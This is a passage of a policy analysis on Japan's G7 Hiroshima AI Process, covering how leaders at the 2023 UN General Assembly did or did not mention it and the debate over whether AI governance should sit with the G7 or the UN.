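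The AP story, which Newsday (2023) also carried, suggests that the Process, four months after its launch, was easy to leave out of a story about the international response to AI. It covered the European Union's rules, the UN's planned advisory board and Britain's plans, but mentioned neither Japan nor the G7. It quoted Dowden's phrase "determined to be in the vanguard" but left out the rest of the sentence, in which he names the Hiroshima process.

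### Specialist observers and the dispute about China

Digital policy professionals noticed the passage. Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, recorded nearly everything in Kishida's five sentences in its digest of the debate, *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023). Its staff used AI to produce first drafts of the digest and then edited them.

The digest also groups speakers by what they supported. Under existing international initiatives on AI, it lists two countries, Japan and the United Kingdom, as naming the Hiroshima AI Process. It lists sixteen countries under calls for new forms of multilateral governance or for global cooperation on AI, so a good number of governments wanted the sort of initiative Kishida was presenting.

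Diplo lists only two speakers as naming the Process, though seven countries and the EU were running it. Several other members' leaders talked about AI. Biden said that AI should be safe before its release to the public, and promised to work through the UN and other, unnamed "international bodies". Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, warned against treating AI as a "free zone without rules" and planned to put the ethics of algorithms on the G7's agenda in 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. Diplo does not list either of them as naming the Process. Leaders have many subjects to cover in a General Assembly speech, and can support a project without mentioning it. Still, the Process seems to have mattered more to Japan, which chaired it, than to most of the other members.

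Diplo's lists call for some caution because the digest contains at least one clear mistake. In the entry for 21 September, Diplo reported that China and France had not addressed digital issues, called the two countries "curiously silent", and searched its own reports back to 2017 to see whether this was normal.

China had in fact raised AI. In *Build a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*, a speech published on the UN's site, Chinese Vice President Han backed the UN as the "main channel" for creating "a widely accepted AI governance framework, standards and norms". The mistake is understandable, since Han's remark was one sentence at the end of a paragraph about nuclear weapons, arms control and clearing mines, though at 33 words in English it was longer than Kishida's sentence on AI.

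If Diplo's staff missed Han's sentence, they could also have missed another reference to the Process. But the United Nations record confirms that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, didn't name the Process.

### Where other governments wanted the rules made

Most of the governments that proposed a particular home for AI governance chose the UN.

| Speaker | Date | Proposal on AI |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | 19 September | An advisory body, and UN talks on a possible new AI organization |
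| Olaf Scholz, Germany | 19 September | Work on the Global Digital Compact, and talks on generative AI as a weapon |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea | 20 September | An international organization under the UN, and a Global AI Forum in South Korea |
| Pedro Sánchez, Spain | 20 September | Help for the UN's technology envoy, and an offer to host a future AI agency |
| Han Zheng, China | 21 September | The UN as "main channel" |
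| Oliver Dowden, United Kingdom | 22 September | A safety summit in November, and work through several forums, including the G7 |

In his speech opening the debate that morning, Guterres recalled that when he mentioned AI to the Assembly in 2017, only two other leaders had used the term. Now, he said, it was "on everyone's lips", so it was not unusual for a leader to raise it in 2023.

Guterres mentioned three possible models for a new organization: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific research. He left the choice to member states. He had already welcomed the idea of a new UN body at the Security Council's meeting on AI in July, as China Daily (2023) reported.

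UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised to appoint the High-Level Advisory Body on AI within the month and to have its recommendations by the end of the year. He named its 39 members in late October, and they published an interim report in December. Diplo lists Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia as supporting the body during the debate, twice as many countries as it lists for the Hiroshima AI Process, although the body did not yet have any members.

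Yoon and Sánchez went further than Guterres. Yoon wanted the new organization to "discuss and set forth rules regarding digital ethics", and Sánchez spoke of a future AI agency as if governments had already decided to create one. The Holy See also supported an international AI organization, for sharing scientific and technical information. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was most worried about weapons that act faster than people can decide, and said a global dialogue on them had to start at the UN.

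Scholz said that only the UN could offer universal representation, a remark about international order in general that he applied to the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Much later in the speech, he warned that AI could "cement the division of the world" if only a few countries gained from it, if algorithms reflected only part of reality, or if only richer countries had access. His speech is the easiest to misread as a criticism of the Process, but he did not connect these two points, and Germany was itself taking part in the Process. Together, the two points would still make a good argument against leaving AI rules to the G7.

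Dowden came closest to endorsing Kishida's project. He said that Britain would work with like-minded allies "in the United Nations and through the Hiroshima G7 process", as well as through GPAI and the OECD. This was a routine statement of existing policy. Britain's foreign secretary had already cited the Process at the Security Council in July, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

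Kishida spoke of dangers to privacy and human rights. Dowden listed deepfakes and cybercrime, but he wanted the November summit to look at the most serious possible risks, including threats to biosecurity and "losing control of the machines themselves". The G7's list of possible principles was general enough to cover both men's concerns.

There is no sign that any of these speakers was responding to Kishida. Guterres and Scholz spoke before him. The later speakers did not refer to his speech in their remarks on AI, and such speeches usually take weeks to prepare. Their proposals show what governments wanted in September 2023, but they don't show how persuasive Kishida was.

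### The G7 or the UN

The main objection to the Hiroshima AI Process is that most of the world had no part in writing its rules. The High-Level Advisory Body quantified this problem in its September 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and a statement by G7 ministers. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mainly in the global South, were party to none.

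The first number is less striking than it looks because the sample included a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have been party to everything in it. The second number, 118 countries, is more serious because it is about three-fifths of the UN's membership.

The absence of these countries could affect the content of the rules as well as their fairness. In its outline, the G7 asked developers to look for risks to society before releasing a system, but a developer has to decide which societies to examine. A chatbot might be safe in English and Japanese but give dangerous medical advice in a language that no G7 official speaks. Governments of countries where that language is spoken would be more likely to ask for tests in it.

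China has pressed the objection hardest. In December 2024, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in a statement that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". In April 2026, a Chinese envoy in Vienna was still calling the UN the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026).

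This position suits China, which has a seat at the UN but not in the G7. Han also wanted the UN to show "full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries", which would make it hard to agree on limits to government surveillance, for example. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, describes China as promoting global norms while keeping domestic control and strategic autonomy. It also finds that China's statements on AI mostly leave out its rivalry with the United States and present the technology as a "development equaliser".

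A government that cares about human dignity could therefore have good reasons to begin with like-minded countries. Dowden made the related argument that liberal democracies should build the capacity to test AI, because openness and free expression help to make it safe. But China's motives are not enough reason to dismiss the objection, because South Korea, Spain and Singapore, which have different political systems from China's, also looked to the UN.

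Japan's reply rests partly on consultation outside the G7. In October 2023 the G7 leaders wrote that the challenges of AI required "inclusive governance", and Kishida had used the Kyoto forum to invite views from outside the group. GPAI, whose members included India and Brazil, took part in the ministers' meeting on 7 September (G7, 2023). However, it took part as an organization, which did not in itself give those two governments a say over the text.

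The Friends Group extended the process beyond the G7, but its members signed up to principles that the G7 had already finished. The UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven initiatives it reviewed, which did not include the Friends Group. Including it would probably have lowered that number only a little, because so many of the group's first members belonged to the OECD and so were not among the 118.

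Japan's better defence is that the code is voluntary, so other governments remain free to ignore it or pass stricter laws. This defence works well as long as the code has little influence. If large developers adopt the code as their standard everywhere, it will affect people in countries that had no part in it, and the objection becomes much stronger. Kishida wanted the rules to benefit the whole international community, so he was hoping for the wide adoption that would give his critics the better case.

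The G7 was much faster than the UN, which did not launch its Global Dialogue on AI Governance until September 2025. The General Assembly did adopt two resolutions on AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China. Governments could agree on the American resolution partly because it committed them to little. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* quotes it as calling AI governance "an evolving area" that needs further discussion.

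Agreement on anything stronger looks difficult. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose centralized control over AI. A UN agency of the kind Yoon and Sánchez had proposed would struggle without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The G7 includes the United States but has no authority over developers in China.
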